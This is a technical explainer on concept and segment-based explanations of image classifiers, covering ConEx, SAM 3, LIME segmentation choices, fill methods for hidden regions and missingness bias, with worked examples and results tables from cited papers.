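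For a new picture, ConEx uses the vector to make a map of where the classifier's activations resemble floppy ears. That alone doesn't show that the ears affected the class score. ConEx therefore multiplies it, place by place, by a relevance map for the class. The relevance map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. Simplified to one number per place, the calculation is

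importance = concept presence × relevance

A place with concept presence 0.8 and relevance 0.5 gets 0.40. If either value is zero, the place gets 0.

Finally, ConEx weights each concept by blacking out the area where it is present and measuring the fall in the class score as a fraction of the original score. If hiding the husky's head lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50, the head's weight is 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. The final heat map is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its weight.

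Elisha and colleagues also replaced the relevance map with maps from other methods. One was SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, which they applied as an ordinary pixel method. These are the insertion scores on ImageNet with ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Map | Alone | Inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.39 | 58.96 |

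SHAP's deletion score also improved, from 15.49 to 9.84. With layer-wise relevance propagation, ConEx scored 59.21 for insertion and 8.34 for deletion, the best of the set.

SHAP gained most because it started lowest. The gap between the best and worst maps in the table shrinks from almost 11 points to 2 once they are inside ConEx, so most of the final score seems to come from the concept maps and their weights. SHAP credited pixels, and ConEx weighted the concepts by hiding them one at a time, so the rise from 47.54 to 56.99 isn't evidence that Shapley values work better when concepts are the players. If two concepts carry the same evidence, both can get a low weight, just as covering one of two huskies may barely change the score. ConEx probably also has some advantage on insertion and deletion scores, because they too come from hiding regions.

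A harder test used the FunnyBirds dataset of computer-generated birds, whose parts researchers can remove cleanly. ConEx scored highest for correctness, at 0.64, and the runner-up scored 0.61. This score is the average rank correlation between the importance an explanation gives each part and the effect of removing that part, rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The two scores therefore correspond to correlations of only 0.28 and 0.22, so even the best method often ranked a bird's parts in the wrong order. People still found ConEx's concepts easier to recognise than those of ACE and MCD.

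The bigger problem is that ConEx can leave out background that the classifier relies on. GPT-4o describes what huskies look like, so "snowy ground" is unlikely to be on its list, and if it were, it would probably fail the requirement to overlap with the dog. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may keep incidental background out of explanations, but if the classifier relies on the snow, an explanation without it is wrong, and a reader has no way of noticing. HU-MCD could show the hands in the frog pictures because it took its candidates from the whole image. ConEx also makes heat maps only for convolutional networks, the older design that analyses a picture through small overlapping windows. For vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and exchange information among all of them, it gives only class-level results.

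Other researchers have linked names to regions differently. *CE-FAM* (2025) adds a branch to the classifier that learns to imitate a model trained on pictures and text, then uses the branch to name and locate concepts. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) builds the classifier itself from regions. The classifier scores each region for each class and adds up the weighted scores, so the explanation consists of the terms of the sum. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 72.0 percent, versus 65.1 percent for the best comparable concept-based classifier. However, this method requires building a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use.

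### Asking for a concept by name

*Segment Anything* (2023) introduced a model that produces an unlabeled mask from a click. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image. On a high-end processor, it takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects.

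Finding regions with a text phrase makes region concepts much easier to produce and compare. Someone can search for "dog ear" in ten thousand photographs and average the attributions, which previously required clustering. In the photograph of two huskies, they can use one phrase to find both dogs and then hide them together.

With SAM 3, the vocabulary comes from whoever types the phrases or from a language model, not from the classifier. If nobody asks for "collar", the collar's effect gets credited to the body or to whatever is left over. ACE and HU-MCD at least group regions by the classifier's activations. SAM 3 groups ten thousand ears because English has a word for them, even though the classifier may not treat them alike.

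The phrases can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They restricted the model to simple noun phrases and did not design it for requests that need reasoning, though a language model can translate such requests into simpler ones.

A mask may also have the wrong name. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 2,146 test cases by editing pictures to make a false description plausible. One showed a teddy bear against snow. Given the phrase "polar bear", SAM 3 confidently outlined the teddy bear. Overall it accepted 21.2 percent of the misleading phrases. The rate was 7.9 percent when only the surroundings had changed, but 66.3 percent when the material had, as with a living dove turned into a crystal sculpture. Grounded SAM 2, a close relative of the system in ConEx, accepted 94.5 percent overall.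 Having GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's masks lowered SAM 3's overall rate to 13.5 percent, although the rate for changed surroundings rose to 12.0 percent.

These pictures are deliberately difficult, and ordinary photographs should cause fewer errors, but a wrong label can still make an explanation false. Hiding the teddy bear and measuring the fall in the class score gives a correct number for that region, but labeling the region "polar bear" turns the result into a false statement about what the classifier used.

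SAM 3 also misses things that are in the picture. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) found in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* that it often returns nothing for phrases that describe a property, such as "transparent object". Part of the model responds to the right area, but a separate score for whether the phrase applies anywhere in the picture can be so low that it blocks every mask. They address this by retraining a copy of that part of the model, with a new component to predict whether the concept is present.

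### Is an object mask a concept?

In everyday use, "yellow" and "striped" are concepts as much as "beak" is, but a mask can only mark where something is. ConEx labels one of its concepts for the hornbill, a large-billed bird, "yellow beak", and Elisha and colleagues say that this lets a user see which attribute drove the prediction. But hiding the beak removes both its colour and its shape, so it can't show which of them mattered. The concept vector doesn't isolate the colour either, because ConEx compares yellow beaks with regions that show other attributes and are mostly not beaks. To isolate the colour, it would have to compare them with beaks of other colours.

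A mask can't mark something absent from the image. One of the artificial classes that Yeh and colleagues created applies whenever two particular shapes do not appear together. In a picture with neither shape, no region can be credited. The absence shows up only indirectly, in pictures that contain both shapes, where hiding one raises the class score. Relations cause a similar difficulty. If a classifier responds to a rider being on a horse rather than beside it, hiding either one lowers the score, so both receive credit, but their relative position gets no value of its own.

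The segmenter's masks also divide the picture largely as a person would. Grobrügge and colleagues think people find HU-MCD's concepts easy to tell apart because Segment Anything learned from masks that people had annotated. That is a reason to expect the concepts to be plausible, but not to expect the classifier to divide a dog into head, body and legs. The classifier may well respond to a kind of fur that runs across all three.

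Defenders of region concepts can fairly reply that activation concepts take more steps to define, and each step can go wrong. TCAV needs example pictures and a trained linear model, and different examples would give a different vector. Yeh and colleagues add that concept examples chosen by people may encode the same confirmation bias that concepts were meant to prevent. The clustering methods require choosing a layer and the number of clusters. Someone must then look at the example regions and say what they have in common. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, people could do this for only 67 percent of HU-MCD's concepts and 46 percent of ACE's.

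Anyone who can run the classifier can test a region concept by hiding the region and measuring how the score changes, without access to the network's internal activations. The result depends on what fills the hidden region and on what else is visible, but it is still a measurement of the classifier being explained. ConEx and CONE-SHAP use activations to find or group their concepts, but they also hide regions to measure how much a concept matters.

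It is safest to label a region only with what hiding it can test. Hiding the beak can support the label "Beak: 0.30", but changing the label to "Yellow beak: 0.30" adds a claim about colour, which needs a separate experiment.

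## Cutting the image into segments

Someone has to decide which pixels belong to a husky's head before hiding it. Explanations of text can use the words already in a sentence as their units, but a photograph has no ready-made division, so the person explaining it has to choose one.

### LIME

Segments became the usual unit through LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 and used in their wolf and husky experiment. LIME divides the picture into superpixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from the list of visible superpixels:

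predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here d is the number of superpixels, xᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and b is the predicted score when all superpixels are grey. The weight wᵢ is the attribution of superpixel i.

Suppose again that only the head and the snow affect the husky score, which is 0.90 with both visible, 0.60 with only the head, 0.50 with only the snow and 0.10 with neither. If all four pictures count equally, the best fit is

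predicted score = 0.125 + 0.45 × head + 0.35 × snow

Each of the linear model's four predictions is off by 0.025, because the snow adds 0.30 when the head is visible and 0.40 when it isn't, but the model can give the snow only one weight, 0.35. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the class scores that the linear model reproduces. It is 0.99 here but can be far lower on real pictures.

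LIME gives a copy at distance D from the original the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It favours nearby copies because a classifier too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost linearly close to one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues also draw the number of visible superpixels at random, so some copies are nearly intact. A common variant instead hides each superpixel with a probability of one half. With 50 superpixels, this variant produces almost no copies close to the original, because nearly all of them lack between 15 and 35 superpixels.

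To keep the explanation short, LIME picks a limited number of superpixels before computing the final weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" the highest score, 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24. The superpixels that counted towards "electric guitar" covered the fretboard, so the mistake is understandable. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) lists 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies as LIME's default settings.

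### How SLIC, quickshift and SAM divide a picture

SLIC, the method of Achanta and colleagues, first spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measured by both colour and position, then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats until the centres settle. Raising the compactness setting gives position more weight relative to colour, which changes the segments from ragged patches that follow colour edges to nearly square ones.

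Quickshift is LIME's default segmenter, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019). Quickshift also describes each pixel by colour and position, but the user doesn't set the number of segments. For each pixel, it estimates how many others are close in colour and position, then links the pixel to its nearest neighbour in a denser spot. Cutting all links above a set length leaves separate clusters, which become the segments. In the paper's comparison on malaria images, explanations built on quickshift agreed least with the regions that people had marked as relevant. Those built on Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outwards from marker points, agreed most. This agreement measures only plausibility, because nobody knew whether the classifier used the marked regions.

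Methods based on colour fail when the boundaries between colours don't match the boundaries of objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) gives the examples of zebra stripes, noisy images and objects that partly cover each other, and lets users draw the segments by hand.

SAM, the model from *Segment Anything*, was trained on object masks and can outline a zebra despite its stripes. To segment a whole picture without a user, it treats each point in a 32-by-32 grid as a click. It produces three masks per click, for up to 3,072 candidates. When Meta generated its public collection of masks, it also ran SAM on 20 zoomed-in crops with another 2,048 points to improve the smaller masks. *Segment Anything Model for Grain Characterization in Hard Drive Design* (2024) describes how the program then discards masks that SAM rates as poor, masks that change when the cut-off for including a pixel shifts slightly, and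 duplicates.

The user has little control over how finely SAM cuts. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that the grid splits a picture into small masks, and that even the best-matching mask for an object usually misses part of it. Picking the mask with the highest confidence doesn't solve this. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), that rule returned only part of a person when the target was the whole person.

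### From overlapping masks to a partition

LIME and Shapley values both need a partition, in which every pixel belongs to exactly one segment. SAM's masks don't form one, because they can overlap and leave pixels uncovered. If the dog and its head are separate masks, hiding the dog also hides the head, so the two can't be switched on and off independently. Pixels that no mask covers stay visible in every altered copy, so their effect goes into the starting score b instead of the explanation.

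Walther, Giraud and Clément (2025), in *Superpixel Anything*, give a recipe for turning the masks into a partition:

1. Drop masks below a minimum area.
2. Where two masks overlap, subtract the smaller from the larger, until no overlaps remain.
3. Keep large uncovered areas as background segments.
4. Let the pixels in thin gaps, which mostly lie along the edges of objects, join a segment nearby.

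Their program then divides each region into superpixels, but these four steps are enough for an explanation by objects.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, a version of LIME that uses SAM's masks as segments. DSEG-LIME drops masks under 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree. A mask becomes the child of another if a large enough share of it lies inside the other, so the mask for a dog's head goes under the mask for the whole dog. The first explanation uses only the top level of the tree. Each region that no mask covers joins the closest segment.

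Suppose SAM returns masks for a dog (12,000 pixels), its head (3,000 of those) and a tree (4,000), but none for the snow that fills the other 34,176 pixels. Walther and colleagues' method gives four segments: head, rest of the dog, tree and snow. DSEG-LIME starts with two, dog and tree, and adds the snow to one of them. If the snow is added to the dog, it makes up 74 percent of the "dog" segment, and the explanation can't show whether the classifier used the dog or the snow. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that filling the gaps makes concepts less distinct. When checking whether a classifier relies on the background, it's safer to keep large uncovered areas as separate segments.

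### A test on scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how much the way an image is divided matters when the rest of LIME stays the same. They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 classes, and trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of them. They then explained its decisions on test pages of invoices, budgets and forms, three classes it often confused. LIME hid segments by painting them black.

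They compared SLIC and quickshift with three other ways to segment a page: boxes that a text-recognition program draws around each piece of text, a 4-by-4 grid, and text boxes plus a grid that covers the rest of the page. To measure rank agreement, they ran LIME repeatedly on the same page, using different random copies each time, and correlated the resulting rankings. A value of 1 means every run ranked the segments in the same order.

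| Segments | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes + one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes + 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
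| Text boxes + 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes + 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes + 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

(The paper's text gives different deletion scores for quickshift, SLIC and the plain grid. These numbers come from its table.)

Text boxes had by far the best insertion and deletion scores, which Telnoff and colleagues attribute to the boxes' match with the structure of a document. Quickshift's rankings were so unstable that two runs on the same page often disagreed. The 4 by 4 grid gave the most stable rankings, even though it ignores the content of the page and cuts through words. Agreement between runs also fell each time the grid around the text boxes was made finer. Stability therefore seems to depend more on having few segments than on having meaningful ones.

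The insertion score is harder to interpret. Adding a background segment to the text boxes cut it from 0.764 to 0.179. With text boxes only, the blank paper belongs to no segment, so it presumably stays visible, and the classifier always receives text on a normal page. Once the background is a segment, hiding it leaves text on a black background. Part of the text boxes' lead may therefore come from never hiding the paper. Their scores also varied a lot from page to page, with a standard deviation of 0.303 around the average of 0.764.

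None of the linear models fitted very well, so even a steady explanation can summarise the classifier poorly. The best R² was 0.571, leaving 43 percent of the variation in the class score unexplained. With SLIC, 78 percent was unexplained.

#### The identification codes

Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that reveals their class. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers relied on these codes for 25 to 50 percent of their predictions and ordinary LIME failed to show it. They therefore checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 pages. With SLIC segments, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a reader looking only at the top few segments would have missed it.

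Telnoff and colleagues explain that a code is small, so SLIC merges it with the surrounding background and dilutes its effect. On at least one page SLIC also spread the code over several superpixels. SLIC put the borders in the wrong places, and having too few segments can't be the whole problem, because a rank of 71 requires at least 71 segments.

The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it includes only pages where the boxes ranked the code first, and leaves out pages where SLIC might have found a code that the boxes missed. Still, a reader relying on the SLIC explanations would have overlooked a known shortcut on ten of these pages.

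### Does the segmenter matter more than the formula?

Papers on perturbation usually present a new formula for turning class scores into attributions. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested whether the formula deserves this emphasis. They recombined the parts of several methods, including LIME and RISE, into more than 300 versions. Testing these on 1,000 ImageNet images with three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) took close to a billion classifier runs.

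They compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC set to 49 superpixels. They also compared giving every pixel in a segment the same value with smoothing, which blends the values of neighbouring segments near their borders. The score is essentially insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, so higher is better. These are averages over different ways of choosing which segments to hide:

| Formula | Grid | Grid, smoothed | SLIC | SLIC, smoothed |
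|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 16.8 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Prediction difference | 14.9 | 16.5 | 17.1 | 17.6 |

Here, SHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights for the copies of the image, and prediction difference is the original score minus the average score with the segment hidden. Without smoothing, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst formulas in a column. With smoothing, the switch adds only 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the same as the gap between formulas. The conclusion that segmentation matters more than the formula therefore holds for ordinary segment explanations but is weaker for smoothed maps.

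The number of altered copies mattered far more than either. With random hiding, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000. RISE scored 16.0 with 50 copies, so the formula did make a large difference when there were that few. LIME probably scored lower because it has to estimate 50 unknowns (49 weights and a starting score) from 50 measurements, which leaves no extra measurements to average out irregularities in the classifier's responses.

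Smoothing also brings back bright areas that fade gradually, so the reader again has to guess where a region ends. The score doesn't measure this drawback. Pihlgren and Främling note that nobody knows whether their score reflects how useful a map is to people. They also didn't test object masks.

Zhang and colleagues compared segmentation methods for LIME on a network whose weights they had set by hand to count coloured pixels. They scored the overlap between LIME's attributions and the pixels that mattered, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored above 0.6 with SAM's segments, between 0.5 and 0.6 with quickshift, and below 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's method, which merges neighbouring areas across weak colour edges. The pictures were ideal for object masks because they consisted of plain patches of colour in which every pixel counted equally. A classifier that uses only a dog's eyes would be a harder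 test.

### DSEG-LIME on photographs

Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with four ordinary segmenters on 100 selected pictures, three of them computer-generated. They adjusted the other segmenters to produce similar numbers of segments, 21 on average, so that none gained from having fewer. Each explanation of the EfficientNetB4 network used 256 altered copies of the picture and showed at most three segments. They then hid those segments to see whether the predicted class changed, and hid everything else to see whether it stayed the same. In addition, 87 people rated explanations of 20 of the pictures from 1 to 5.

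| Segmenter | Class changed when top segments hidden | Class kept with only top segments | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (DSEG-LIME) | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |

The top segments were much more often necessary with SAM than with the other segmentation methods, but hardly more often sufficient. This would make sense if SAM puts the whole object into one segment, because hiding that segment removes the object, while hiding three superpixels leaves pieces of it visible. The explanations covered 17 percent of the image with SAM and 15 percent with SLIC, so area doesn't explain most of the difference.

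DSEG-LIME did worse than SLIC (1.12 against 0.81, lower is better) on a version of the deletion test that removes segments one by one until the class changes. With three newer variants of LIME, SAM's segments did better than SLIC's, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50. On ResNet-101, a network with a smaller input size, the lead over SLIC on the first test shrank to 56 pictures against 40. Participants clearly preferred object-shaped explanations, but they judged how well each explanation fitted the predicted class, so their ratings measure plausibility.

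SAM can also fail completely. In a picture of a hermit crab on sand, it returned the entire image as a single segment, which made an explanation impossible. SLIC's superpixels still gave a usable explanation of the same picture.

#### Going one level down

Because DSEG-LIME keeps the tree of masks, it can split the most important segments into their children and run LIME again. Knab and colleagues tried this on a picture of a horse-zebra hybrid. EfficientNetB4 has no class for the hybrid, and its top answer was "zebra", with a probability of 0.17. The first explanation highlighted the whole animal. The one after the split highlighted the parts with zebra-like patterns, which better explains why the network chose "zebra" over "sorrel", its class for the horse.

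The extra detail made the explanations worse on average. The number of pictures where hiding the top segments changed the class fell from 72 to 45, and the number where those segments alone were enough to keep the class fell from 77 to 63. The weights varied more between repeated runs, and the average time rose from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds. The highlighted area barely changed, from 17 to 16 percent of the picture. The likely causes are that the same 256 copies were used to estimate more weights, and that when one part of an animal is hidden, the classifier can still use the others.

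### How large should a segment be?

Fewer segments give steadier explanations because each has a larger effect to measure. This is the same arithmetic that counted against single pixels, with a rise of 0.85 in the husky score to share out. For 1,000 copies, half of them with a given segment visible, and a standard deviation of 0.3, the sampling error is about 0.3 × √(2/500) = 0.019. (The regression can do better by accounting for the other segments, but the pattern is the same.)

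| Segments | Average share of the score | Share divided by error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| 49 | 0.017 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

When an image is cut into 16 segments, an average segment can be distinguished from the noise, but with 300 the ranking of most segments is close to random unless many more copies of the image are used.

Larger units also give more compact explanations. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, took attributions for individual pixels and looked for a small region that keeps the predicted class at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 percent. They built the region from either single pixels or whole SLIC superpixels. Across six image datasets, superpixels generally gave smaller and less fragmented regions at high confidence levels, and the share of predictions they preserved was closer to the chosen level.

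A segment larger than the decisive detail can hide that detail. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows mathematically that, for smooth classifiers, the weight LIME gives a segment is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Evidence for and against the class cancels out in this sum, so a segment with strong evidence on both sides can get a weight near zero and look unimportant.

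A practical rule is to begin with the fewest segments that keep the main objects and the background apart, then split the most important segment and repeat the calculation. Some methods automate the splitting, but it's easy to do by hand. Suppose that hiding the husky's whole head lowers the score by 0.40. Splitting the head into eyes, ears and the rest, and hiding each alone, could give any of these results:

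| Eyes | Ears | Rest of head | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Report the eyes, because "head" hides the detail that matters |
| 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Keep the head, because its parts contribute about equally |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Keep the head for now and hide the parts in pairs, because the classifier can do without any one of them |

As with the photograph of two huskies, the small drops in the last row don't mean that the head is unimportant. Splitting the head further would make the drops even smaller, and a reader who saw only the results for the small parts would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the head.

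It also helps to run LIME several times on each division of the image and compare how it ranks the segments. If splitting a segment makes the ranking change from run to run, using more perturbed copies of the image may stabilize it. If that doesn't work or would take too long, the coarser explanation is more reliable.

Splitting only the top-ranked segment can still miss a shortcut. On ten of the scanned pages, the identification code ranked about 39th on average with SLIC, so someone who kept splitting the top segment might never have reached it. It's therefore worth splitting large background segments too, even if they rank low, and giving any text, logo or printed mark its own segment from the start.

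## Removing a segment from the image

Once the picture is in segments, we need to know the class score without some of them. We can't delete a husky's head from a photograph the way we delete a word from a sentence, because a convolutional network requires a value for every pixel. We have to replace the segment's pixels with other values, and the choice of values can change which segment comes out as the most important.

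### The value function

The value function, v(S), gives the class score when only the segments in the set S are visible. Gu and colleagues define it by combining the original picture with a baseline image that supplies the fill:

picture for S = original pixels in the segments in S, fill pixels everywhere else

v(S) = class score of the picture for S

When S contains every segment, v(S) is the classifier's original score, whatever the fill. When S is empty, v(S) is the score of the fill alone. Shapley values divide up the difference between these two scores, so the fill affects the total as well as each segment's share. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapBPT* that we can always subtract the empty score from every v(S), so that the empty set scores zero. The Shapley values stay the same because they depend only on differences, but readers can no longer see what the fill scored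 by itself.

In this invented example, the husky's body stays visible and doesn't affect the score, so only the head and the snow matter. The grey column repeats the scores from earlier sections.

| Visible | Grey fill | Blur | Generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Head only | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Snow only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of head** | **0.45** | **0.80** | **0.10** |
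| **Shapley value of snow** | **0.35** | **0.05** | **0.30** |

Each segment's Shapley value is the average of its effects on the score when it is revealed first and when it is revealed second. With grey fill, revealing the head first raises the score by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and revealing it after the snow raises the score by 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so the head's Shapley value is 0.45.

The photograph and the classifier are the same in all three columns, but the head ranks first when segments are greyed out or blurred, and the snow ranks first when they are replaced with generated content. If the head is removed, an image generator will probably draw another dog's head, so the score stays at 0.80 and the real head gets little credit. Blurring smudges the head but leaves the snow white, so the snow gets almost no credit.

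### What each replacement tests

None of the three columns is simply wrong, because each answers a different question.

| Replacement | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another flat colour | What if a flat patch covered this segment? | The patch may look like something itself |
| The segment's own mean colour | What if the segment lost its texture but kept its overall colour? | Colour evidence remains |
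| Blur | What if the segment lost its fine detail? | Large shapes and colours remain |
| Generated content | What if something else realistic were here? | The generator may redraw the object |
| Layer-wise masking | What if a convolutional network processed only the visible area? | Requires access to the network's layers |
| Dropping patches | What if a vision transformer processed only the visible patches? | Removes whole square patches |

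No flat colour is neutral for every classifier. Zhang and colleagues knew the right colour for their hand-built network because its pictures had a very dark grey background, with red, green and blue values of 20. The sliding-patch method passed their faithfulness test when the patch was this grey and failed when it was pure black, although the two are hard to tell apart by eye. Nobody knows the right colour for a classifier trained on photographs, and there may not be one.

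Some kinds of image have a natural replacement value for removed segments. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) sets removed parts of a CT scan to the value for air, which avoids adding false dense tissue. According to the paper, the result may still be unlike real scans.

Painting each segment in its own mean colour hides less than using one colour for all segments, though it looks less intrusive. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels and found that mean colours changed the class probability less than any single colour did. The difference grew as the superpixels got smaller, because a small superpixel is already nearly uniform. Blur has a similar problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly recognise the class of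 pictures they had blurred completely.

Filling the removed segment with generated content keeps the picture closer to a real photograph, which is why *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) prefers it to masks and blur. It works best when most of the picture is visible. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generator to alter pictures towards the classifier's second-choice class. It changes at most half of each picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. Computing Shapley values requires many pictures with more than half hidden. With three equal segments, for example, four of the eight combinations hide at least two thirds of the picture.

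The generator's replacement for a segment also depends on its training pictures. If most of the huskies in them stood on snow, it may replace the snow with more snow. The husky score would then barely change, and the explanation would fail to show that a classifier relies on snow when it does.

The best replacement also depends on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baseline images for integrated gradients, the pixel method that moves from a blank image to the real one. Switching from an all-zero image to uniform random noise raised one quality score from 0.591 to 0.618 on EVA-02, a vision transformer, but lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 on ResNet-101.

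### Removing input inside the network

Vision transformers don't need replacement pixels for a removed segment. They turn each square patch of the image, typically 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers that includes its position. The later layers accept any number of patches, so Jain and colleagues drop the ones they want to remove and leave the rest with their original positions.

Segments rarely follow patch borders. Jain and colleagues drop a patch if any part of it belongs to a removed segment, so removing the husky's head also removes a strip of snow around it. With a smaller segment, such as an eye or a collar, much of the removed area may lie outside the segment. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) avoids the mismatch by using patches as the units, but a square patch has no obvious name.

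Convolutional networks can't drop patches, as *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) points out. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed layer-wise masking for them. At each layer, the method does the following:

1. It fills the hidden cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, just far enough in for the layer's small filter to work there.
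2. It runs the layer.
3. It keeps every output that depended on at least one visible cell and sets the rest to zero.

Near the end, the network normally averages over the whole picture. The method averages only over the visible cells, so that the signal isn't weak just because the visible area is small.

The padding in the first step prevents a false edge. If the visible cells next to a hidden one have the values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the hidden cell gets 0.7. A zero would create a sharp jump that edge-detecting filters would respond to. Elisha and colleagues use a version of this method to build ConEx's concept vectors.

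### Missingness bias

A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in most training sets, so the classifier may respond to it erratically. The class score changes because of what replaced the segment, but the explanation attributes this change to the loss of the segment. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

One experiment blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and ran ResNet-50 on the results. With half of each picture hidden at random, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter hidden, the changed predictions mostly had little to do with the picture. A small vision transformer, with the hidden patches dropped from its input, usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. For a picture of a flatworm, for example, it predicted "flatworm"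 or "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked squares for each pair of colours. The rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. Hiding the squares that LIME ranked highest also changed the network's predictions about as quickly as hiding random squares did.

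A better method of removing segments improves LIME's explanations. Balasubramanian and Feizi used LIME to explain 512 pictures, removing segments with black, grey and layer-wise masking. They then covered the 20 top-ranked segments with grey and measured the classifier's accuracy, where lower is better, as in the deletion test. With quickshift segments, accuracy fell to 0.57 for the explanations made with black, 0.35 for grey and 0.23 for layer-wise masking. The advantage of layer-wise masking is convincing because the test itself used grey, which should have favoured the grey explanations.

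Missingness bias also distorts the tests used to compare explanations. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of their network, one of which reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They knew the true ranking of the attribution methods. The insertion test's ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the true ranking on the unpredictable version, compared with 0.42 on the other.

#### Correcting the output instead

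Training the classifier on pictures with missing parts reduces the bias but changes the classifier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct its logits:

corrected logits = W × original logits + b

The correction's parameters, W and b, are chosen so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the original prediction for the full image. Because the bias grows with the hidden area, a separate correction is recommended for each level of masking.

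The motivating example is a vision transformer that detects brain tumours. Blacking out irrelevant parts of a scan changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Hiding parts of an image with black can therefore bias transformers too. Across medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced the bias as much as retraining or changing how the network handles missing input, and sometimes more.

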